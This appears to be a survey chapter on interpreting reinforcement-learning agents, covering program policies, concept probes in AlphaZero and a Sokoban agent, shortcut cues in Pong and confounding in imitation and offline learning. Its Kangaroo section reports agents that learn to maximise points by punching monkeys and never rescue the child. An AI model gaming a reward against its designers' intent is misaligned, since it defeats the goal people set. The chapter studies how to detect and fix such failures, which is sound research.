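More expressive tests can also make a tree smaller. To decide whether the ball in Pong is above the paddle, an ordinary tree needs many tests because it can only compare each height with fixed numbers. INTERPRETER, which Kohler and colleagues presented in 2024, also allows tests on the difference between two variables, so a single test such as "ball height − paddle height < 0" is enough. It imitates a network much as VIPER does, ignores variables that never change and translates the finished tree into a short Python program.

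With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games and on two simulated robots, but they failed to control two others that have to walk or hop. Ordinary trees performed far worse than the networks in the Atari games, even with many nodes. All the Atari programs received nearly perfect object positions from OCAtari.

The researchers then edited some of the programs by hand. In Seaquest, the agent had learned to shoot enemies but usually left the divers it had collected under water, because the game gives no reward for each diver. The researchers added one line at the top that makes the submarine surface when it has a diver. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. In Pong, they removed a shortcut by replacing the opponent's position with the ball's in one test. No single program matched the network in Tennis, so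 they extracted a 32-node program for each side of the net. The two programs combined worked better than a single 64-node program.

In a user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's policy for Pong as easier to interpret and trust than those of three other systems, including NUDGE. The study measured opinions and did not test whether participants could predict the policy's actions or correct its mistakes. The researchers made the edits themselves, already knowing what was wrong.

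Another example from Kohler and colleagues shows that a short program can be hard to understand even when it is perfectly faithful. They copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after planting, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. Their program has only five tests and chose the same action as the expert every time. But its first test is whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and no test uses the number of days alone. Someone who read only the program would have trouble discovering that the expert's rule depends only on the number of days since planting.

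## Describing what a network has learned in human concepts

Even a perfectly faithful program, like the one for fertilising maize, can be hard to understand. Another approach leaves the network as it is and describes its plans or internal activity with named concepts that people already use, such as "there is a skull on the left" or "the king is safe".

### Why not follow another plan?

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for answering users who ask why an agent did not follow a different plan. It requires only a simulator of the task and a list of concepts, each with a classifier that detects whether the concept is true in a given state, whereas methods that answer such questions from a causal graph require advance knowledge of which variables affect which.

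Their example is a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to reach a key. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and walk to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't simply walk left instead of jumping. In the simulator, walking left fails at that point, so the program looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must be true for the action to work:

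1. It lists the concepts that are false in the state where the action failed. Suppose these are "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left".
2. It takes random walks from states along the two plans to collect nearby states, and tries the action in each.
3. Whenever the action works, it crosses out every listed concept that is false in that state, because a precondition would have to be true there.
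4. It answers with a concept that is still on the list.

Suppose walking left works on an empty platform when the agent has no key. This rules out "on a ladder" and "holding the key" as requirements, leaving "no skull on the left", so the program concludes that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left. If the program rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

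The user then asks about attacking the skull, a move the researchers added to the game for this example. The attack works but costs more than jumping. To explain this, the program finds the lowest cost of attacking among the sampled states in which a given concept is true. It reports that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, compared with 20 for the whole original plan. The program starts with one concept per action and allows more only if the resulting costs don't add up to more than the original plan's. The minimum of 500 is an estimate, since the samples may have missed a state where attacking costs less.

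Both answers describe the rules of the game, not the network. They show why the user's plan is worse, but the network may have chosen its own plan for unrelated reasons. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly with its model of the task. They warn that if it doesn't, the explanations could lead people to trust the agent too much.

### Confidence and user studies

A concept can stay on the list by luck, especially if it is true almost everywhere. The program therefore calculates a confidence for each one. Let b be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and q the share of all states in which it is true. If the action works in a state where the concept is true, the new probability is:

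b / (b + q(1 − b))

Suppose the probability b starts at 50%. If the concept is true in 20% of states, one such observation raises b to 83%. If it is true in 99.95% of states, a hundred observations raise b to only 51%. This simple version assumes perfect classifiers, but the full calculation allows for their errors.

The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge and on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In these variants, the penalty for pushing the box is 10 instead of 1 if a switch is off or if the player stands on a pink cell.

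| Test | Concepts, with their negations | Average classifier accuracy | Confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma, three failed actions on screen 1 | 20 | 99.7% | Just over 50% |
| Montezuma, one failed action on screen 4 | 20 | 99.7% | 86% |
| Sokoban, cost of pushing with the switch off | 36 | 99.5% | 99.96% |
| Sokoban, cost of pushing from pink cells | 64 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

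The program found the correct concept every time, including in a third Sokoban variant in which the box would not move until the switch was on. The low figures for Montezuma come from concepts such as "not on a rope", which are true in nearly every state. These figures understate the evidence, because the formula scores each concept separately and does not count the elimination of all its rivals. However, the researchers chose the alternative plans and the Montezuma concepts themselves. Thirteen students supplied the Sokoban concepts after playing the game. The tests therefore show that the search works when the right concept is on the list.

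In a first user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an answer that named the missing precondition to one that only identified the failed action. For costs, Sreedharan and colleagues give the number who preferred the answer with concepts as 16 of 20 in their main results but 14 of 20 in their appendix. A preference by 14 of 20 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

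In a second study, students played the Sokoban variant with the compulsory switch. After an invalid action, the game restarted and showed them either the missing precondition or a heat map of the areas that most influenced a trained agent. The 23 students who saw preconditions finished in 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the 25 who saw heat maps. This is good evidence that naming a rule helps people learn a game, but the study didn't test whether they could predict what an agent would do.

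### Probing a network's activations

Researchers describe the network itself by examining its activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named concept from these numbers. For the concept "holding coffee", an analyst would run the coffee robot's network on many states and record the activations for each state, along with whether the robot is holding coffee. The analyst would then fit the probe to some of these records and test it on the rest.

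Most probes are linear, meaning they calculate a weighted sum. Suppose a layer has three activations, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, and the probe's weights are 0, 2 and −1 and its constant is −1. The sum is 0 + 3 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.3, which the logistic function converts into a 91% probability that the robot is holding coffee.

The probe has to be simple because a large classifier could learn the concept on its own, even if the network had not. Researchers also train the same kind of probe on the raw input for comparison. The input already contains all the information the network has about the current state, so no layer can add to it. If the probe does better on the activations, the network has put the information into a form that is easier to use.

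### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concept in its network can't have come from human games. The network estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network for concepts such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, which they took from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

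They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during its million training steps. For numerical concepts they measured accuracy by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. The probes failed on some other concepts, many of them about pawns.

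Where a concept appears in the network can also be informative. Probes detected the opponent's threat of checkmate increasingly accurately in later layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. For threats in general, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell, so an analyst who studied only the last layer would have missed this information. Later layers may have used and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

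McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, became useful for this after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats became useful from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

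The agreement between the probes and Kramnik's assessment makes it more plausible that the concepts matter to AlphaZero's play. But McGrath and colleagues stress that probing measures correlation, not causation. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that usually accompanies it, such as a row of pawns in front of the king. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there.

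### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further and changed the activations. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. It is model-free, so it has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Its network has three layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

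The researchers probed for two concepts on every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". These concepts describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label them only after an episode had ended. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a single square predicted both concepts far better than a probe on the raw board.

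The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In some examples, the network extends a route forwards from a box or backwards from a target, or replaces a short route that won't work with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately. This suggests that the network gradually improves a plan, although the evidence that it evaluates and revises plans comes mainly from selected examples.

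To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They steered it towards the long one as follows:

1. Take the weights that the probe uses to recognise "never", and add them to the 32 numbers for squares on the short route.
2. Add the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route.
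3. Count a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

Each kind of level had 200 versions, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, the researchers added random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates for changes to each layer:

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
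| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The probe's weights still did much better, most clearly in the third layer, and the results with random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The levels were handmade for this test. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in other environments.

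### Decoding a concept, using it and changing it

These experiments test three different claims: that a concept can be decoded, that the network uses it, and that changing it changes behaviour. If a probe detects "holding coffee" in the robot's network, the concept can be decoded, but the network may not use it to choose a route. If an analyst adds the probe's weights to the activations and the empty-handed robot drives to the office, changing the concept has changed the robot's behaviour. Even then, the change may have produced activations that never occur in normal operation, so the robot might usually rely on something else. Conversely, if the network stores the same information in two places, changing one may have no effect even though the network uses the concept all the time.

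The best evidence on the third claim for AlphaZero comes from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The researchers represented strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles as directions in the network's activations. When they shifted the activations slightly along a theme's direction, the network solved more of that theme's puzzles. The gain was largest for the directions that had best identified their themes in tests.

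| Claim | AlphaZero | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | Strong evidence for many human concepts | Strong evidence for both directions of movement |
| The network uses it | Human concepts predict its evaluations, but this is a correlation | Changed plans lead to the matching routes, and extra updates improve the plans |
| Changing it changes behaviour | Shown for strategic themes in puzzles | Shown on handmade levels |

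The second claim is the hardest to establish because it concerns what happens when nobody interferes. Bush and colleagues offer further evidence for it from copies of their agent saved after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easier to decode also tended to gain more from standing still at the start, as one would expect if the agent used that time to plan. But the decoding and the gain could both have improved because training was making the agent better at everything.

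### Concepts without a name

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they miss whatever the chosen vocabulary has no word for. An analyst who probes for king safety and mobility will learn only about those concepts, even if the network's strength comes from something else. Schut and colleagues complain that researchers have tried to force what machines know into what humans already know.

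One reply is that a method can detect when its vocabulary is incomplete. The program of Sreedharan and colleagues does this when it has ruled out every concept it was given. They suggest then showing the user a heat map of the important parts of the screen and asking for a concept that describes them. But the program doesn't always detect the gap. Suppose a door opens only when a hidden generator is running, and a lamp is always lit at the same time. If the vocabulary includes the lamp but not the generator, the program keeps "the lamp is lit" as a possible explanation, and the user gets a wrong answer with no warning.

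A probe's mistakes can also point to a missing concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much more favourably than Stockfish's evaluation function did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The function can ignore such captures because a separate search deals with them, but AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. The researchers hadn't looked for this difference in advance, but they had to recognise the pattern themselves, which would be harder if it were unfamiliar.

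Schut and colleagues give the most direct reply by looking for concepts without starting from a list of names:

1. Pick positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with weaker lines that it rejected.
3. Find a direction in the activations that scores the preferred line at least as high as the weaker ones at every move. (For concepts that a plan avoids, the comparison is reversed.) Among the possible directions, choose the one with the smallest total weight, which favours simple concepts.
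4. Check that the concept is teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero trains on positions that illustrate it, and should then choose AlphaZero's move more often in new examples.
5. Check that the concept is new. It must be easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games.

The teachability check removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty check removed 27.1% of the rest. The novelty check compares a concept only with the recorded games of strong players, so it can't show that no human has ever had the idea.

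The remaining concepts have no names, so the researchers taught them by example. Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into numbers of puzzles, the results were:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
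|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. The provoked pawn move weakens the black king's position, which lets White sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying the solutions.

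All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. The improvement could also come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The results are encouraging evidence that people can learn from concepts they have no word for, but don't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts.

Schut and colleagues also drew graphs connecting the new concepts to familiar ones. The concept in the bishop puzzle, for example, was strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a reader some idea of what the concept involves, but they again rely on human vocabulary. The search also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, so it can miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated form.

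## Policies that succeed for the wrong reason

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and earns a point when the other player misses. Deep RL agents easily beat the game's built-in opponent. Importance maps (heat maps of influential pixels) highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that these agents relied mainly on the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

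This works because the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. If the ball's height is spread evenly over 156 pixels, an estimate based on the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 4 pixels, and the agent's paddle is 16 pixels high. An agent that lines up with the opponent therefore returns most balls, and learning anything else would add little reward. The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that correlates with success in training but doesn't cause it.

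Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer this cue because the ball flickers on the screen. That could explain the behaviour of agents that play from images, but it is less convincing for the researchers' symbolic agents, which showed the same habit even though they read object positions from the game's memory.

### Hiding and freezing the paddle

The causal graph has the same shape as the one for the barometer, the air pressure and the storm:

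opponent's paddle ← ball → right place for the agent's paddle

The ball's height determines both the position of the opponent's paddle and the place where the agent needs to be, and no arrow leads from the first to the second. The importance maps raised no suspicion because the opponent's paddle does matter for deciding where to aim the return shot, and the maps show only that an object influences the action, not how.

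An intervention can distinguish between the two explanations. One modified game makes the opponent's paddle invisible but lets it keep playing. Another freezes the opponent's paddle after it returns the ball. In a causal model, freezing replaces the paddle's usual equation, "follow the ball", with a fixed value. Suppose the opponent's paddle stops at a height of 60 pixels and the ball arrives at 100. An agent that relies on the ball moves to 100, while an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle moves to 60 and misses by 40 pixels.

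When the paddle was hidden, both the deep agents and the symbolic ones fell to the level of random play. But hiding an object also produces an image unlike any in training, which alone could disrupt a network. Freezing the paddle is a cleaner test, because every object stays on the screen and the game becomes easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of freezing on a scale from −21 to 21. DQN fell from 19 to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15. A PPO agent that received images with the background removed fell only from 18 to 12, so the same learning algorithm can depend much less on the shortcut when its input is different.

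### How a tree exposed the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem with agents they call SCoBots, short for "successive concept bottleneck agents". A concept bottleneck forces all the information that reaches a decision through quantities with names. A SCoBot has two of these bottlenecks, one for objects and one for relations between them:

1. An object extractor lists each object's category, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
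2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by PPO to choose actions from these values.
4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

In Skiing, one path through the tree was reassuring because it made the agent steer right if the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the corresponding path tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This was direct evidence only about the agent that the tree controlled. Tests on the modified games then confirmed the hypothesis that the deep agents did the same.

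To repair the SCoBot, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 for the version that could use the opponent's position, and it also played well when the paddle was hidden. It won by returning steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. Extra reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent. (Kohler and colleagues fixed the same shortcut by changing one test in a finished program.)

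Removing the opponent's position from the agent's inputs prevents the agent from using it for anything, including aiming. The agent can do without this information in Pong, but that may not be true in other games.

### Results on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained each type of agent three times per game, for 20 million frames. For the "guided" SCoBots, they pruned the inputs and, in some games, added rewards.

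| Game | Deep PPO | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
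| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

The researchers' conclusion that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game is roughly true of the unguided version, but guidance made the agent clearly worse than the deep one in Boxing. The deep agents were also weak baselines. With an older version of the Atari environments, the same algorithm, PPO, scored 13,297 in Kangaroo instead of 790. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO on the newer version for ten times as many frames and reached 13,525. The comparison of BlendRL with neural PPO lists the same PPO scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest, so it has the same problem.

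In the main tests, OCAtari read object positions from the game's memory. To imitate a real detector, the researchers made OCAtari miss objects 5% of the time and shifted positions at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as those trained without it in every game except Kangaroo. These agents were the neural versions, not the trees copied from them, so the test doesn't show whether the readable policies would work with a noisy detector.

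Trees also depend more than networks on the designer's choice of relations. Removing the relations noticeably hurt the trees in six games but the neural versions in only one. Unlike a network, an ordinary tree can't work out such relations from the positions.

The researchers themselves, not independent experts, chose what to prune and wrote the extra rewards after seeing how the agents behaved. The Pong case shows that a readable policy can help its developers find a previously unknown fault. No one has tested whether other people would find such faults, or how often.

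### When the reward is at fault

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue the child, but punching monkeys earns more points in total. Both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots scored fairly well without completing the level. Unlike the Pong agent, which pursued the intended goal using the wrong cue, the Kangaroo agents correctly learned what earned the most points, which was not what the designers wanted.

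Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the child. The agent gets 1 point for each pixel it moves in the correct direction along a platform (left on some, right on others) and 0.2 points for each pixel it climbs. The guided SCoBots then completed the level every time. But this reward practically describes the route, so the result shows that a designer can steer the agent without showing that the agent can work out where to go.

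Their first new reward for Skiing was based on the agent's position relative to the two flags of each gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it down the slope. Named concepts make such rewards easy to write, but the designer still has to check how the agent behaves.

### Easier games, lower scores

The Pong result doesn't show how common such failures are. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance, because a failure on a harder game could just mean that the game is harder, whereas a player who has understood the task should cope with an easier one.

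To check that the variations were easier, the researchers ran an online study with one variation for each of 15 games. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played its variation for 15. The researchers give the number of participants as both 134 and 128. According to their appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions. Average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze.

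The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The table gives average scores before and after the change:

| Variation | Humans | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
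| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and then calculate the relative change. This measures how well a player adapts rather than how well it plays. In Pong, where random play scores −20.6, PPO fell from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a drop of 85%. Humans went from 5.4 to 8.4, a rise of 55%, although they still lost heavily.

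IMPALA, a purely neural agent, remained above expert human players on average over all the variations, and its score hardly fell in Pong. Yet it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting and correcting data may help, but they didn't test this, and IMPALA also used a more complex network than most of the other agents.

Performance fell least for the tree-based SCoBots, by about 20% overall and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Part of this advantage is almost automatic, because a change of colour on the screen does not affect object positions read from memory. Readable inputs and a readable policy reduce the problem but do not solve it, since all the object-based agents still did much worse in most cases when the variation changed how the game worked.

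Two features of the design limit the comparison with humans. Every participant played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, although practice alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores. The variations can also change which points are available. In Kangaroo, an agent that has learned to earn points by punching monkeys loses its source of points when the monkeys are removed, so its score of 0 probably reflects the badly chosen reward more than a misleading cue.

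A drop in score shows that a policy is fragile, but not which cue it relied on. In Boxing, the network may simply have failed to recognise a red player. Researchers traced the failure to a particular object only in Pong. Each agent had trained on a single unmodified game, so these results do not apply to agents trained on many games or on varied versions of one.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

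Shortcuts also appear in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is masked, the same network learns to look for pedestrians and drives well.

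Ordinary testing misses this. Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains ten stops, each with ten steps of braking. The policy "brake if the light was on at the last step" is wrong only at the start and end of each stop, or 20 times, so it agrees with the driver 98% of the time. It does equally well on new recordings of the same driver. But if this policy drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started. In the recordings, the light predicted braking because the driver was already braking, and that link disappears when the driver is no longer in control.

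de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the observations. In Pong, for instance, they drew it on the screen as a number. The network with this extra information predicted the expert's actions better on recordings it had not seen, but earned less reward when it played. They also cite driving experiments by other researchers in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely.

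Their remedy is to try out different hypotheses about the causes:

1. Describe the observation by n separate variables. Each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, or 1,024 for ten variables.
2. Train one network for all of them. In each training example, hide a random subset of the variables and tell the network which ones are hidden.
3. Let the network act with different subsets hidden, and record the reward. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in the states where these versions disagree most.
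4. Estimate how much each variable helps or harms, and keep the subset that does best.

In the car example, policies that can use the light fail to brake and policies without it stop in time, so the search drops the light. The recordings alone could not distinguish the two kinds of policy, because both fit them. de Haan and colleagues report that their method needs far fewer expert queries than DAgger. However, it requires observations described as separate variables, which a camera does not supply.

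*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the 2019 demonstrations added the misleading variable by hand in simplified environments. It addresses one common case, in which the network infers the previous action from past observations, and does so without access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use the fact that an experimenter can usually choose a system's starting state. No earlier action of the expert produced that state, so it cannot carry the misleading link. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never hides a variable that influences the expert, but they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

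### Correlations created by the agent's own habits

An agent that learns by trial and error would soon discover that waiting for the brake light does not work. But its own behaviour can also create misleading correlations. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only once, at the start, but can remember it. It then travels along a corridor and has to choose the goal of the same colour at the end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step.

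A well-trained agent might take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, its location tells it which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly:

correct goal → signal → first move → location

The agent's policy creates the arrow from the signal to the first move. With random moves, an agent on the upper path has a 50% chance of having seen green, compared with 100% under the trained policy. If something outside the agent puts it on the upper path, the chance is 50% again, because do(location = upper) removes the arrow into the location. Suau and colleagues call this effect "policy confounding".

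They tested it by training agents with PPO in the normal maze and then adding a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. The average return over ten trials fell sharply. An agent that relies only on its location now picks the wrong goal, although it could have remembered the right one. The situations the ice creates were already possible before, since the agent could always have changed paths by itself, but it had stopped doing so.

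Suau and colleagues call a summary of the past Markov if it is enough to predict the reward and the next summary after any action in any state. In the maze, the smallest Markov summary contains the signal and the location. A summary is π-Markov if it is enough to make these predictions in the states that policy π visits and for the actions π takes there. Under the trained policy, the location alone is enough after the first move. A network that discards whatever it doesn't need for prediction can therefore end up with a summary that works only while the agent follows the same policy. Training makes this more likely, because the agent explores less and repeats the same few routes.

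*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from the problem in imitation learning, where the learning agent does not help create the correlation. Pong fits neither account exactly. Delfosse and colleagues measured the 99.6% correlation while a random agent was playing, so it comes from the opponent's program and not from an expert's or the agent's habits. They also recount the case of CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels created the correlation by always placing a coin at the end. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents still headed for the end.

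These differences affect which remedy can work. In the maze, forcing the agent to change paths occasionally during training would give it experience in which the location and the signal don't match, although Suau and colleagues say they have no complete solution. In Pong, more exploration would hardly help, because the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does. Someone has to change the game or the agent's inputs, and they can only do that if they first suspect that the agent is relying on the opponent's paddle.

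## Learning which variables cause which

The Pong agents relied on a misleading cue in their observations. An agent that learns from other people's records can also be misled about the effect of its own actions.

Suppose a hospital wants to learn a treatment policy from its records. Half of its patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and the treatment helps both groups:

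| Patients | Survival with treatment | Survival without |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 90% |
| Severe | 60% | 40% |

Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors treat 400 severe cases and 100 mild ones. Of these 500 patients, 240 + 95 = 335 survive, or 67%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 40 + 360 = 400 survive, or 80%. A program that compared only these totals would stop treating people. The treatment looks harmful because doctors give it mainly to the patients most likely to die.

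Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Adjustment removes its influence by calculating survival separately for each level of severity z and then averaging over all patients:

P(survive | do(treat)) = Σ P(survive | treat, z) P(z)

With treatment this gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, and without it 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. The misleading 67% comes from weighting the same two survival rates for treated patients differently, 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%, because 80% of the treated patients are severe cases. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula within each state and uses the adjusted probabilities to update the value function.

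Adjustment works only if the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome, and if doctors treat some patients but not others at each level of severity. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also make the estimate worse. If the treatment saves lives by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure after treatment hides part of the benefit.

An agent that learns by acting largely avoids confounding. Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that if an agent takes the full state into account and nothing unobserved affects both its action and the outcome, observing an action and intervening to take it give the same prediction of the outcome. Confounding is therefore mainly a danger for offline RL, which learns from records of someone else's decisions.

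It can return when a model trained on such records starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's games correctly predicts that an opened box contains the prize. If the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. Its chance of finding the prize is only 50%, but it still predicts a prize because it treats its own guess as if it were the expert's informed choice.

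### When nobody recorded severity

The most reliable solution is an experiment. If the hospital assigns treatment at random, severity no longer affects who gets it, and the plain survival rates are correct on average. If an experiment would be too dangerous or unethical, the records still limit how many patients could have survived with or without treatment. Of 1,000 patients, 335 were treated and survived, and 500 were untreated. If everyone had been treated, between 335 and 835 would have survived. By the same reasoning, between 400 and 900 would have survived if no one had been treated. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the records alone whether the treatment helps.

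A proxy, a recorded variable that reflects a hidden one, can narrow down the estimate of a treatment's effect. Suppose severity is hidden, but a blood test is high for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. But adjusting for the test result as if it were severity gives 72.6% survival with treatment and 72.0% without, a benefit of only 0.6 points when the true benefit is 12.5.

An analyst who knows the test's error rates can do better. Of the 335 treated survivors, 225.5 have a high result on average. If S of them were severe, then 0.9S + 0.1(335 − S) = 225.5, so S = 240, which is the true number. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the whole table. The calculation assumes that, once severity is fixed, the test result is unrelated to treatment and survival.

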